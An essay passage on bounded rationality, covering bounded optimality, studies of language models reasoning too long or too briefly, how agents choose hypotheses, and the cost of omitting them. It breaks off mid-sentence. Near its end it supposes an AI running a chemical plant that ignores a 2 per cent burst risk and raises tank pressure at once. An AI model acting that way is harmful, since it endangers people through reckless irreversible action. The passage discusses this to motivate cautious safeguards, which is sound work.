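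The objector can ask what makes the policy rational if the agent hasn't justified it. Russell and Subramanian answer by judging the whole program instead of each decision.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish several meanings of "rational". The agent in the five-step objection is close to what they call *calculatively rational*, meaning that it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. They give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Such a program loses on time, and they regard calculative rationality as a poor goal because the program's actual behaviour is absurdly far from rational.

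They propose *bounded optimality* instead. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ the average utility of what happens when program $l$ runs on that machine in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. A bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

This definition needs no separate penalty for delay, because a program that acts too late gets worse results. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that the definition is attractive because some program always meets it. A finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best. Programs can achieve perfect rationality only in the simplest environments.

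The best program is hard to find. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory has about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs, far more than the objector's $2^{100}$ hypotheses. Russell and Subramanian don't identify the best of these, but they do find the best program for a much simpler case, in which an agent has a few decision procedures and must choose which to run and in what order.

Their model is a machine that sorts letters by postcode and has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives exactly 8 seconds later, the machine should use the slowest procedure. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds, using the slowest procedure gives an average quality of only 0.21, because the machine usually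 runs out of time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.25, and no other order does better.

An agent that doesn't know its deadline can do at least as well as one that does, if its machine is four times as fast. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeps the best answer so far. For a deadline of $t$ seconds, the first program in this series designed for at least $t$ seconds is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen had it known the deadline. That program is designed for less than $2t$ seconds, and together with all the earlier ones it takes less than $4t$ seconds on the original machine, so the faster machine finishes them all in time.

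This also deals with the regress, since the designer optimises once and the agent runs the result. Designers have limited time too and must decide when to stop designing, but the process that produces a program need not involve deliberation. Evolution, which involves none, produced animals that stop thinking and act.

A bounded-optimal agent is rational on average, in the environments it was made for. Its program may make individual choices that look foolish, and a program that stops at the right time in one environment may stop at the wrong time in another. Step 4 requires every policy that stops early to be irrational, but on this account the irrational policy is the one that never stops. The objector can fairly say that nobody can prove a real machine's stopping policy is the best one, but that is not enough to establish step 4.

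### Models that reason too long or too briefly

Current language models provide a test of learned stopping policies. Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to a marker that ends the reasoning, and training adjusts that probability. Several 2025 studies found that the models of the time stopped too late on some problems and too early on others.

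Xingyu Chen and colleagues documented overthinking in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2025). Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the model QwQ-32B-Preview produced 13 solutions in a row. On sets of mathematics problems, the first solution contained the right answer in more than 92 per cent of cases, so most of the later work had no value in Russell and Wefald's sense.

In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues studied 4,018 attempts by AI models to fix faults in real software. They scored each attempt by how far the model had relied on internal reasoning when it could have tried something and looked at the result. Attempts with higher scores failed more often. When the researchers picked the attempt with the lower score, performance improved by almost 30 per cent and computing costs fell by 43 per cent. The failures resemble those of Dennett's robots, which kept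 reasoning when they needed to act. But difficult faults may cause both long reasoning and failure, so the correlation alone doesn't show that overthinking was to blame.

More reasoning can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models simple questions with distracting details. In one kind of question, you have an apple and an orange, are given an irrelevant probability about the variety of fruit, and have to say how many fruits you have. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more the details distracted them. In the formula for the value of computation, more computation can't lower the expected quality of an ideal, coherent agent's choice, because the agent can always ignore the result. Further thinking can be a bad idea for such an agent only because of the time and other resources it uses. Real models lack this guarantee,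 so they have an additional reason to stop early.

Models can also abandon a good idea too soon. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Yue Wang and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to mathematics competition problems. Wrong answers were on average 225 per cent longer than right ones and contained 418 per cent more changes of approach. More than 70 per cent of the wrong answers included at least one correct line of thought that the model then abandoned. The models spent too little time on each idea, although they spent too long on the problem as a whole. Discouraging them from using words that introduce a new approach improved accuracy without retraining.

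Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used an even simpler method in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). Whenever their model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced the marker with the word "Wait" so that it would keep reasoning. Its score on one competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent, but the competition had only 30 problems, so this meant two more correct answers.

It is harder to judge whether a model is right to stop early on a very hard problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported that as puzzles got harder, models reasoned for longer up to a point and then for less time, although they had room for more. The researchers treated this as a limitation, but further thought has little value if a puzzle is beyond a model's abilities. Vul and colleagues compare such cases to throwing a ball of paper from the Empire State Building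 at a bin on the ground, where there is no point in aiming carefully.

Developers can train a model to make these judgements better. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* describes a method that rewards right answers but subtracts a penalty for unnecessary reasoning, based on the value of computation. The researchers had models generate reasoning, trained them on the examples that earned the highest reward, and repeated the process. The three models they tested used 20 to 37 per cent fewer tokens than with standard methods, without performing worse.

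Some problems do benefit from an enormous amount of thinking. *From Grind to Grasp* cites a result that OpenAI announced in September 2026. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, produced some 130 billion tokens, and proved that the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. The paper recommends comparing systems by what they achieve at each level of work, since one may do better with a little work and another with a lot.

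## How limited agents choose the hypotheses they consider

Besides a stopping policy, which settles how long it thinks, an agent needs a way to choose which hypotheses to consider. Johannes Kepler spent years trying to reconcile observations of the planets with circular orbits, and tried several other shapes before he came to the ellipse. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) argue that he had failed to come up with the right hypothesis, rather than simply preferring circles to ellipses. They also point out that people often come close to the Bayesian ideal when given the full list of hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to produce the list themselves.

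### Searching from a starting point

Dasgupta and colleagues propose that people search for hypotheses by a version of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the method that moves from one hypothesis to the next without ever adding up the probabilities of them all. From the current hypothesis $h$, the reasoner thinks of a similar one, $h'$, and moves to it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(e\mid h')\,P(h')}{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}\right).$$

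A proposed hypothesis always replaces the current one if it is more probable, and sometimes does if it is less probable. The reasoner then judges the probability of a hypothesis by the share of steps spent on it. With unlimited steps, this share would equal the posterior probability. People stop much sooner, so their answers depend on which hypothesis they started with.

Suppose a patient's illness is stomach flu with probability 0.50, stomach cancer with 0.02, respiratory flu with 0.40 or a cold with 0.08. At each step the reasoner thinks of one of the other three hypotheses at random and applies the rule. The table shows the chance that the reasoner then has a stomach illness in mind.

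| Starting hypothesis | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach flu | 68% | 57% | 54% | 52% |
| Stomach cancer | 33% | 48% | 50% | 52% |

The reasoner often stays with stomach flu because it is probable enough, but stomach cancer is so improbable that the reasoner drops it for the next hypothesis that comes up. Two of the three alternatives are not stomach illnesses.

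In the model, the reasoner starts from any examples named in the question. If there are none, it usually starts from something fairly typical of the category. So "stomach flu or any other stomach illness" should seem more probable than "a stomach illness", and "stomach cancer or any other stomach illness" less probable, although all three phrases describe the same possibilities.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this prediction with everyday scenes. They told 59 people about one object in a scene, such as a table, and gave them 20 seconds to estimate the chance that the scene also contained an object whose name began with a certain letter. Some questions included typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C"), some included odd ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe) and some included none. On average, typical examples raised the estimates and odd ones lowered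 them.

A second experiment, with 180 people, used the same examples in different scenes. A coffee maker, for instance, is typical near a sink but odd near a road. Only out-of-place examples lowered the estimates, and this time typical examples did not detectably raise them.

If the errors come from stopping early, they should grow when people have less time or attention. The evidence is mixed. When people had only five seconds to answer, typical examples had a larger effect on faster answers, but odd examples did not. When people had to remember three digits while answering, the effect of odd examples grew but the effect of typical ones didn't.

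Two simpler explanations fit less well. If people drew each hypothesis independently of the last, naming an example could only add to the total, so odd examples would never lower an estimate. If people started from the probability of the named example and adjusted upwards, they would have no reason to go above the estimate they would have given without the example, so typical examples would never raise an estimate.

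The experiments don't show whether people tend to move from one hypothesis to a similar one. The researchers fitted the results with a version of the model in which the next object could be anything, however unlike the last. An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman provides evidence for smaller steps. People watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed lower, as one would expect if people started at the number on the wheel, moved away from it in small steps and stopped too soon.

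Local search favors hypotheses near its starting point, so it is less fair than the random draws that could answer premise 1. A burglar who starts at 4417 and changes one digit by one each time will reach 4418 long before 9052, even though the two are equally good guesses. This bias is useful if good hypotheses tend to be close together, as they are for the safe that clicks but not for the silent one.

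### Planning with part of the problem

An agent can also save effort by simplifying a single model of the world. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to steer a dot through mazes on a screen. Besides some fixed walls in the middle, each maze had seven obstacles, so there were $2^7=128$ ways to choose which obstacles to keep in mind. Ho and colleagues give each choice $c$ a value,

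$$V(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|.$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the plan that would be best if the obstacles in $c$ were the only ones, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan does in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in $c$.

For example, suppose an agent loses one point for each step it takes through the maze and one for each obstacle it considers when planning. If it considers two particular obstacles, its plan takes 12 steps and it loses 14 points. If it considers all seven, its plan still takes 12 steps, but it loses 19 points. If it considers only one of the two, it goes the wrong way round the other, so its plan takes 16 steps and it loses 17 points. The best choice is therefore to consider those two obstacles and ignore the other five.

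In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings followed the model's predictions, as did the ratings of people who saw the obstacles only before they started to move and so had to plan the whole route in advance.

An obstacle far from the best route can still matter, for instance by blocking a shorter one. Ho and colleagues designed mazes with such obstacles and afterwards asked people which of two places had held an obstacle. The model's predictions matched both how accurately people answered and how confident they were.

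People might remember such obstacles only because they stand out, or because moving through the maze draws attention to them. To test the first possibility, the researchers showed other people the same patterns for the same length of time but gave them a task that required no planning. To test the second, they had another group follow a trail of crumbs along routes that earlier participants had taken. The model still explained part of the planners' memory that neither group's answers could explain. It also remained predictive when tested against ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the route and the attention it would get as a by-product of searching through possible moves.

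The formula describes a good simplification but doesn't give a quick way to find one. An agent applying it directly would have to make a plan for each of the 128 simplified mazes and try every plan in the full maze, which takes far more work than planning in the full maze once. Like Dennett's R2D1, it would be busy working out what to ignore. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people calculate this way, and they leave open how people find such good simplifications.

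Part of the answer may be that people attend to regions instead of judging each obstacle separately. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalyses Ho's data and adds a new experiment. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were aware of its nearest neighbours, even after controlling for the obstacle's own importance. A model that averages each obstacle's importance with that of its neighbours within three squares predicted people's reports better than the original model. People also came closer to the ideal simplification when the important obstacles were all on the left or all on the right.

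Attending to a region of a maze takes much less work than comparing 128 simplified mazes. It sometimes includes an irrelevant obstacle or misses a relevant one, but that did little harm in these mazes. People solved 95 per cent of them in under 20 seconds with close to the fewest possible moves. Surprisingly, they were faster in trials where their awareness was further from the ideal, perhaps because the maze's layout affected both speed and awareness.

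Experience also helps people find good simplifications. *From Grind to Grasp* cites early studies of chess in which experience changed what players recognised in a position and what they examined. An expert may never consider moves that a novice has to work through.

All the obstacles in these mazes were on the screen, so people only had to choose from what they could see. The microbiologists who missed penicillin had a harder task, because they had to think of the missing hypothesis themselves.

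### A price for departing from habit

Counting obstacles works for mazes, but not for a decision in which there are no obstacles to count. In 2013 Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed a more general way to charge for thinking, based on how far it moves an agent from what it would have done anyway. The agent starts with a *default policy* $p_0$, which gives each option $x$ the probability that the agent would choose it without further thought. It then looks for the policy $p$ that maximises

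$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x)-\frac1\beta\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the *divergence* of the new policy from the default, which is zero if the two are the same and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between utility and information. The best policy has a simple form:

$$p(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}.$$

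If $\beta$ is near zero, the penalty for using information is so large that the agent keeps to its default. If $\beta$ is very large, there is almost no penalty, and the agent nearly always picks the best option that had a nonzero probability under its default.

An agent can follow this policy without calculating the sum. It draws an option from the default, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(x)-U_{\max})}$, and draws again if it rejects the option. Here $U_{\max}$ is the highest utility available. The table compares two agents choosing among 1,000 options, one with utility 1 and the rest with utility 0. The first agent's default gives every option the same probability, while the second's gives the good option a 10 per cent chance.

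| $\beta$ | Even default: chance of the best option | Average draws | Informed default: chance of the best option | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 23% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 13% | 129 | 94% | 9.4 |
| 10 | 96% | 957 | almost 100% | 10 |

An agent with an even default needs nearly a thousand draws to find the good option reliably, roughly in line with premise 3, but ten are enough with the informed default. Most of the reduction therefore comes from what the agent learned before it faced the decision.

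Bayes' rule is a special case of this theory in which the options are hypotheses, the default is the prior, and the utility of a hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the evidence. With $\beta=1$, the best policy is the posterior. With a lower $\beta$, the agent moves only part of the way from its prior to the posterior, so it underreacts to evidence in order to process less information.

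The theory takes the default probabilities as given, and an option with a default probability of zero stays at zero however large $\beta$ is. The theory can describe an agent that neglects a hypothesis it already has, but it doesn't explain how the agent comes up with a new one.

Information is also a poor measure of computing time, because working out which way to change a decision can take far more work than the size of the change suggests. A regulator who starts out equally likely to approve or reject a drug, and ends up certain to approve it, has moved by one bit. By this measure, choosing between two actions never takes much work if the agent starts out evenly split between them. Yet Liu proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee such a regulator a better result than a fixed action would.

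### Procedures that bid for control

An agent that doesn't know which default to trust can let several compete. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces one decision after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. It has a list of procedures, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call these procedures hypotheses, although a procedure recommends what to do and need not describe the world. In each round the agent holds an auction:

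1. Each procedure bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every procedure on the list receives a small allowance, which shrinks from round to round.

A procedure that promises more than it delivers loses wealth over repeated wins, until it can no longer outbid the others. For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1, and 0 otherwise. An overconfident procedure recommends the bet and promises 0.9, while a reliable one recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. If the overconfident procedure starts with a wealth of 2, pays 0.9 each time, and the digits are 0, 1 and 0, its wealth falls to 1.1, rises to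 1.2, then falls to 0.3. It can now bid only 0.3, so the reliable procedure wins, and can keep winning indefinitely because it receives the same 0.6 that it pays.

The allowance lets a procedure that has lost wealth win again later. In the paper's example of a suitable schedule, the first procedure on the list receives $1/n$ in round $n$. If its wealth has fallen to 0.3 by round 1,000, it can outbid 0.6 again around round 1,350. If this happens in round 1,000,000, recovery takes about 350,000 rounds. The agent never rules the procedure out, but tests it more and more rarely.

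The auction meets a two-part standard of rationality. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a procedure keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must have followed the procedure's recommendations often enough, and with bad enough results, that the rewards fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

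Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet this standard with limited computation. Suppose a program can list the procedures, and each takes at most some constant multiple of $g(t)$ steps in round $t$. Then there is an agent that meets the standard in about $g(t)\,q(t)$ steps, where $q(t)$ must grow without limit but can grow extremely slowly. The agent starts with a few procedures and adds others over time, so it never runs infinitely many at once.

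The extra factor is unavoidable because an agent that meets the standard needs more computation than the procedures it judges. Suppose an agent that runs within a multiple of $g(t)$ steps tried to cover every procedure that runs equally fast. One of those procedures could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it would never test the procedure. It would therefore fail the standard, provided it kept facing real choices and kept expecting a reward below 1.

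The theory also handles a decision that a perfect reasoner cannot make consistently. An agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or an option that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program would choose the guaranteed reward and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every mathematical fact would know which option its program selects, and would then do better by choosing the other, which is a contradiction. The auction agent learns from its rewards that it gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it settles on the guaranteed reward.

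This gives premise 1 a form that a limited agent can obey. The agent must not ignore a procedure on the list forever if that procedure keeps promising more than the agent expects, but it can act in every round without first considering the whole infinite list.

The guarantee holds only in the long run, which may be very long. Under the example schedule, the procedure in place $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$, so the hundredth procedure would need more than $10^{2600}$ rounds to accumulate 0.6. A schedule that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ also meets the conditions of the theorem and reduces the wait to about nine million rounds, which is still a long time if the hundredth procedure is the good one.

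To test a procedure, the agent also has to do what it recommends. No single test can ruin the agent, because rewards stay between 0 and 1 and each round is a separate decision. Real decisions lack these safeguards, and some recommendations are dangerous to try even once.

Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their theory with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. Designing a bounded-optimal program is hard in general. The auction provides a general method, but the agent may behave badly for a long time before the method starts to work.

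### A market in mathematical claims

The auction resembles *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016. They wanted to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. They treat each claim as a share that pays £1 if the claim turns out to be true, and use the share's price as the claim's probability. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell with limited computing time.

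The standard is that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Suppose the market charged 15p for a share in the claim that a remote decimal digit of π is a 7, and kept doing so for later digits. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a simple program could keep selling these shares and make an average of 5p on each, without limit. To prevent this, the market must bring its prices down towards 10p, unless some quick program can find a better pattern.

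Logical induction therefore gives the sensible answer about remote digits that a coherent agent cannot. Its prices become coherent in the limit, though they may be incoherent at any given moment. The known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

The main difference is that the market produces probabilities and the auction produces choices. Using the market's probabilities to pick the action with the highest expected utility can fail, because a bet about what would happen if the agent took an action is settled only if the agent takes it. Traders who price an action as disastrous can deter the agent from ever taking it, and then they never lose money on the bet. The auction avoids this because it pays out only on what the agent does, and it makes the agent try any recommendation that keeps promising more than the agent expects.

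Another way to repair the market is to have the agent occasionally choose at random. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that an agent of their kind could be built from a logical inductor in this way. But they are reluctant to make randomness a requirement of rationality, and they don't know whether their theory can be extended so that the agent's estimates become coherent, as the market's do.

### Agents smaller than their world

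*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent that is part of its world cannot escape the problem with a larger computer, however big, even though one would let it run more procedures or try more hypotheses.

Lewandowski and colleagues place the agent inside its environment, unlike AIXI, which stands outside its environment and has unlimited capacity. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can imitate any computer, so some finite pattern of cells could in principle be an agent, with some cells for its memory and others for its inputs and outputs. However large that pattern is, the grid around it is larger. The agent perceives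 only the part of the grid that affects its inputs, and the rest can hold more than the agent has room to represent.

On this view, a larger agent can model more of the world, but no agent within the world can model all of it, because a complete model would have to include the agent itself.

Lewandowski and colleagues also conclude that an agent in this position should never stop learning. Since it can't store everything useful, it does best to replace what it knows as its circumstances change. The formal version of this claim depends on the agent's goal, which is to maximise what they call *interactivity*. In their experiments, they measure this by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with an agent that has stopped. An agent that stops learning scores zero by that measure, so the result is partly built into the goal. An agent with a modest task in a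 stable part of its world might lose little by stopping.

In the experiments, standard deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler, linear networks did better as they grew. Adding capacity therefore doesn't ensure that a system will keep replacing its old hypotheses with better ones.

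## What it costs to leave hypotheses out

An agent smaller than its world has to leave some hypotheses out. How much it loses depends on how probable the missing hypotheses are and how much is at stake if one of them is true.

### A limit on the loss

Let $d$ be the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that the agent drops. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then a weighted average,

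$$EU(a)=(1-d)\,EU_{\text{kept}}(a)+d\,EU_{\text{dropped}}(a),$$

where the terms on the right are the action's expected utility under the kept and the dropped hypotheses. The agent picks the action $b$ that does best under the kept ones. Suppose some other action $a$ would really have been better. Under the kept hypotheses, $a$ does no better than $b$. Under the dropped ones it can do better by at most $R$, the difference between the best and worst possible results. So

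$$EU(a)-EU(b)\le d\,R.$$

If $d$ is 0.01 and $R$ is 100, the agent loses at most 1 on average. Suppose a café owner is deciding how much ice cream to order for a weekend, and the best and worst results differ by £100. If the owner ignores possibilities with a total probability of 1 per cent, the owner loses at most £1 on average. The owner loses nothing if the remaining possibilities favour the chosen order by more than about £1.01, because the ignored ones could not have changed the choice.

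The bound does not depend on how many hypotheses the agent drops, whether one or $2^{100}$, so we can't conclude from the count in premise 2 alone that leaving them out makes the agent perform worse.

The bound doesn't help, however, when very many hypotheses are equally probable. An agent that considers 100 of a safe's 10,000 possible combinations leaves out 99 per cent of the probability, and a trillion hypotheses out of $2^{100}$ equally probable ones cover only about one part in $10^{18}$. The actual loss may still be small, because the bound assumes that the omitted hypotheses disagree with the agent's choice as strongly as possible. For example, the decision whether to call a locksmith is the same under all 10,000 combinations, so considering one is as good as considering them all. An agent that draws its hypotheses at random from the posterior can also use Hoeffding's inequality, which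 doesn't depend on $d$.

Very large stakes are a worse problem. If $d$ is one in a billion but $R$ is $10^{12}$, the agent could lose 1,000. A simplicity-based prior doesn't prevent this. Forty extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a trillion, but forty bits are also enough to type "9^9^9", a number with more than 369 million digits. The stakes a hypothesis can describe grow much faster than its prior shrinks, so the bound never lets an agent with unlimited utilities ignore all hypotheses beyond some length. Most theories avoid this by assuming that rewards lie in a fixed range.

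The agent may also be unable to tell what $d$ is. Suppose it considers only fair coins and drops the hypotheses that a coin has two heads or two tails, which have a combined prior of 0.001. The coin then lands heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin does this about once in a million attempts, while a two-headed coin does it every time. If half of the dropped prior belonged to two-headed coins, $d$ has risen from 0.001 to 0.998. The agent still assigns a probability of 0.5 to heads on the next toss, and it cannot discover its mistake by comparing the hypotheses it kept.

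### When the truth is missing

A set of hypotheses is *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the truth. Updating on more evidence then makes the agent more confident without making it right.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, which it initially treats as equally likely: that the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, and that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, the agent gives odds of about 630,000 to one in favour of 40 per cent, because the posterior only compares the hypotheses with each other and 40 per cent is closer to the truth. The agent would then sell a ticket that pays £1 on heads for 45p, and lose 5p on average each time.

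With independent observations and a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior always ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest *relative entropy* from the truth. Relative entropy measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts than the truth does, in average bits per observation. Here it is 0.03 bits for the 40 per cent hypothesis and 0.13 bits for the 70 per cent hypothesis.

If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. For example, an agent tossing a fair coin might consider only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40 per cent or 60 per cent, and start with even odds between them. Its odds then depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. After 1,000 tosses, an unremarkable surplus of 32 heads gives odds of more than 400,000 to one for 60 per cent. If tails were later ahead by 32, the agent would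 be just as sure of 40 per cent.

An agent's hypotheses are especially hard to make complete enough to include the truth when it has to predict other agents. If they do include the truth, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*, the agent's Bayesian predictions converge on the right ones even when the future differs from the past. But when two agents predict each other, the true hypothesis for each must describe an agent that is predicting it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues construct idealised agents that meet the condition, and call doing so a central and non-trivial challenge.

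An agent whose hypotheses are all wrong may not even find the one nearest the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example. A computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it picks a horizontal position at random between −1 and 1, and a height that varies randomly around zero. On tails, it puts the point at position zero and height zero. The curve that best predicts the height is therefore a flat line. The Bayesian learner considers polynomials from the flat line up to curves of degree 50. All its hypotheses wrongly assume that the heights are equally scattered everywhere, although half of the points have no scatter.

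Given 100 points, the learner produced a wavy curve that predicted badly. In a version with many separate inputs instead of powers of one input, the posterior moved to increasingly complex hypotheses as the sample grew, even though the flat line had a substantial prior. The points at zero caused the poor predictions, although they lay exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them from the training data, the learner did very well. A mixture of wrong curves can match uneven scatter better than any single curve, so Bayes' rule favours the mixture even though it is worse at predicting heights.

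Their remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gave to the evidence to a power $\eta$ below one:

$$P_\eta(h\mid e)\propto P(h)\,P(e\mid h)^{\eta}.$$

Their method sets $\eta$ from the data. For the polynomials it set $\eta$ to about 0.4, so ten observations counted about as much as four would in standard Bayes. The method predicted far better than standard Bayes when the hypotheses were wrong and was hardly worse when they were right. It is still unclear how often real data cause this kind of failure in standard Bayes.

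### Making room for the unimagined

One precaution is to add a *catch-all* hypothesis, "something nobody has thought of", with a prior of perhaps 1 per cent. This keeps the probabilities of the other hypotheses from adding up to 1, but Bayes' rule also needs the probability of the observations under each hypothesis, and the catch-all is too vague to determine it. Suppose again that a coin lands heads 20 times, and the only other hypothesis is that it is fair. The catch-all's posterior rises to 99 per cent if we assume it gave this result a probability of one in 100, but falls to 0.001 per cent if we assume one in a billion.

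The catch-all has no utilities either. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) fills this gap by assuming that an unforeseen event would turn out as well or as badly as similar foreseen ones, which in practice means raising the probabilities of the foreseen events. The approach fits the behaviour of people who feel there must be a catch in a lottery that looks too good to be true, although they can't say what it is.

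An agent can sometimes estimate how likely a surprise is from how often it has been surprised before. Suppose an engineer has traced 99 breakdowns of a machine to ten different causes. By a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, the chance that the next breakdown has a new cause is 1 in 100. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses a more general rule. After $T$ observations of $k$ different kinds, the probability of a new kind is

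$$\frac{\sigma k+\theta}{T+\theta}.$$

The number $\theta$ reflects how strongly the agent expected novelty at the start, and $\sigma$ reflects how much past surprises raise that expectation. De Morgan's rule has $\theta=1$ and $\sigma=0$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 instead, the engineer's chance of a new cause is 6 in 100. Schipper works out which betting patterns correspond to each rule, so one could infer both numbers from a person's choices. The rule assumes that each observation arises in much the same way as the last. It doesn't indicate how harmful a new cause would be, so it can help estimate $d$ but not $R$.

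When the agent discovers a new hypothesis, it has to take probability from the old ones. Under a principle called reverse Bayesianism, it keeps their ratios the same. If the engineer had given a faulty fuse a 60 per cent chance and a loose cable 40 per cent, and now gives a newly discovered cause 10 per cent, the fuse drops to 54 per cent and the cable to 36. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) addresses a related case, in which the evidence itself involves possibilities the agent had never considered. Its solution is to let the posterior cover more possibilities than the prior did.

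An agent can discover many times that its hypotheses left out the truth without learning that they may do so again. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly abandon their beliefs after surprising observations, yet are certain each time that the truth is among their current hypotheses. It contrasts them with an agent that knows its hypotheses may be incomplete but doesn't know which ones are missing. If the agent knew, it could give them some probability.

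People disagree about whether such an agent may act on its best guess, especially when the action is meant to benefit the distant future. On one view, so many of the consequences are unimagined that any estimate of an action's value is arbitrary, and someone who cares equally about everyone affected should suspend judgement about which action is better. Opponents object that this argument would also apply to eating a sandwich, since nobody can put a limit on the dangers they haven't thought of. Defenders of the first view reply that people understand how sandwiches work and have eaten many safely, but have no comparable record of influencing the distant future. The opponents respond that each sandwich is new too, so one always has to judge which past cases are similar enough.

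Some also argue that unimagined consequences cancel out, because they are as likely to favour one action as another. If so, the two actions do equally well under the dropped hypotheses, and an agent loses nothing by choosing based on the ones it kept. This is reasonable for a choice between two brands of sandwich, but less so when one action is familiar and reversible and the other is new and permanent, because there has been less chance to discover the new one's faults. An agent can take that into account even if it can't list the faults.

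Neither view supports step 4. Someone who suspends judgement still has to choose what to do, and doing nothing also has consequences they haven't imagined. The list of hypotheses will never be complete, so an agent that waited for it would never act.

### Omissions that make an agent bolder

If a machine skips the hypothesis that its action does harm, it becomes more dangerous, and it also acts sooner. This counts against the objector's inference that a machine that skips hypotheses is too incompetent to be dangerous.

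Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and is considering whether to raise the pressure in a tank. Under most hypotheses this increases output, but under one, with a posterior probability of 2 per cent, the tank bursts. A system that considers this hypothesis has a reason to inspect the tank first. If the system leaves it out, raising the pressure is the best action under every remaining hypothesis. Further thought then has no value by Russell and Wefald's rule, so the system raises the pressure at once.

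Choosing the best-looking plan makes such mistakes more likely. If a system compares 1,000 plans and overlooks a serious danger in three, those three look better than they are and are more likely to be chosen than they should be. Suwandi makes the same point about agents that plan with a learned model, which tend to choose actions whose value the model overestimates.

Some researchers therefore want AI systems to consider more hypotheses before acting, especially the alarming ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee whose members have different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' forecasts, the others can outweigh the one who correctly predicts harm. Using the most alarming forecast ensures that the committee doesn't underestimate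 the danger.

### A cautious rule

Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues need a way to decide which ones count. They rank the hypotheses $h_1,h_2,h_3,\dots$ from the highest posterior to the lowest and keep $h_n$ if

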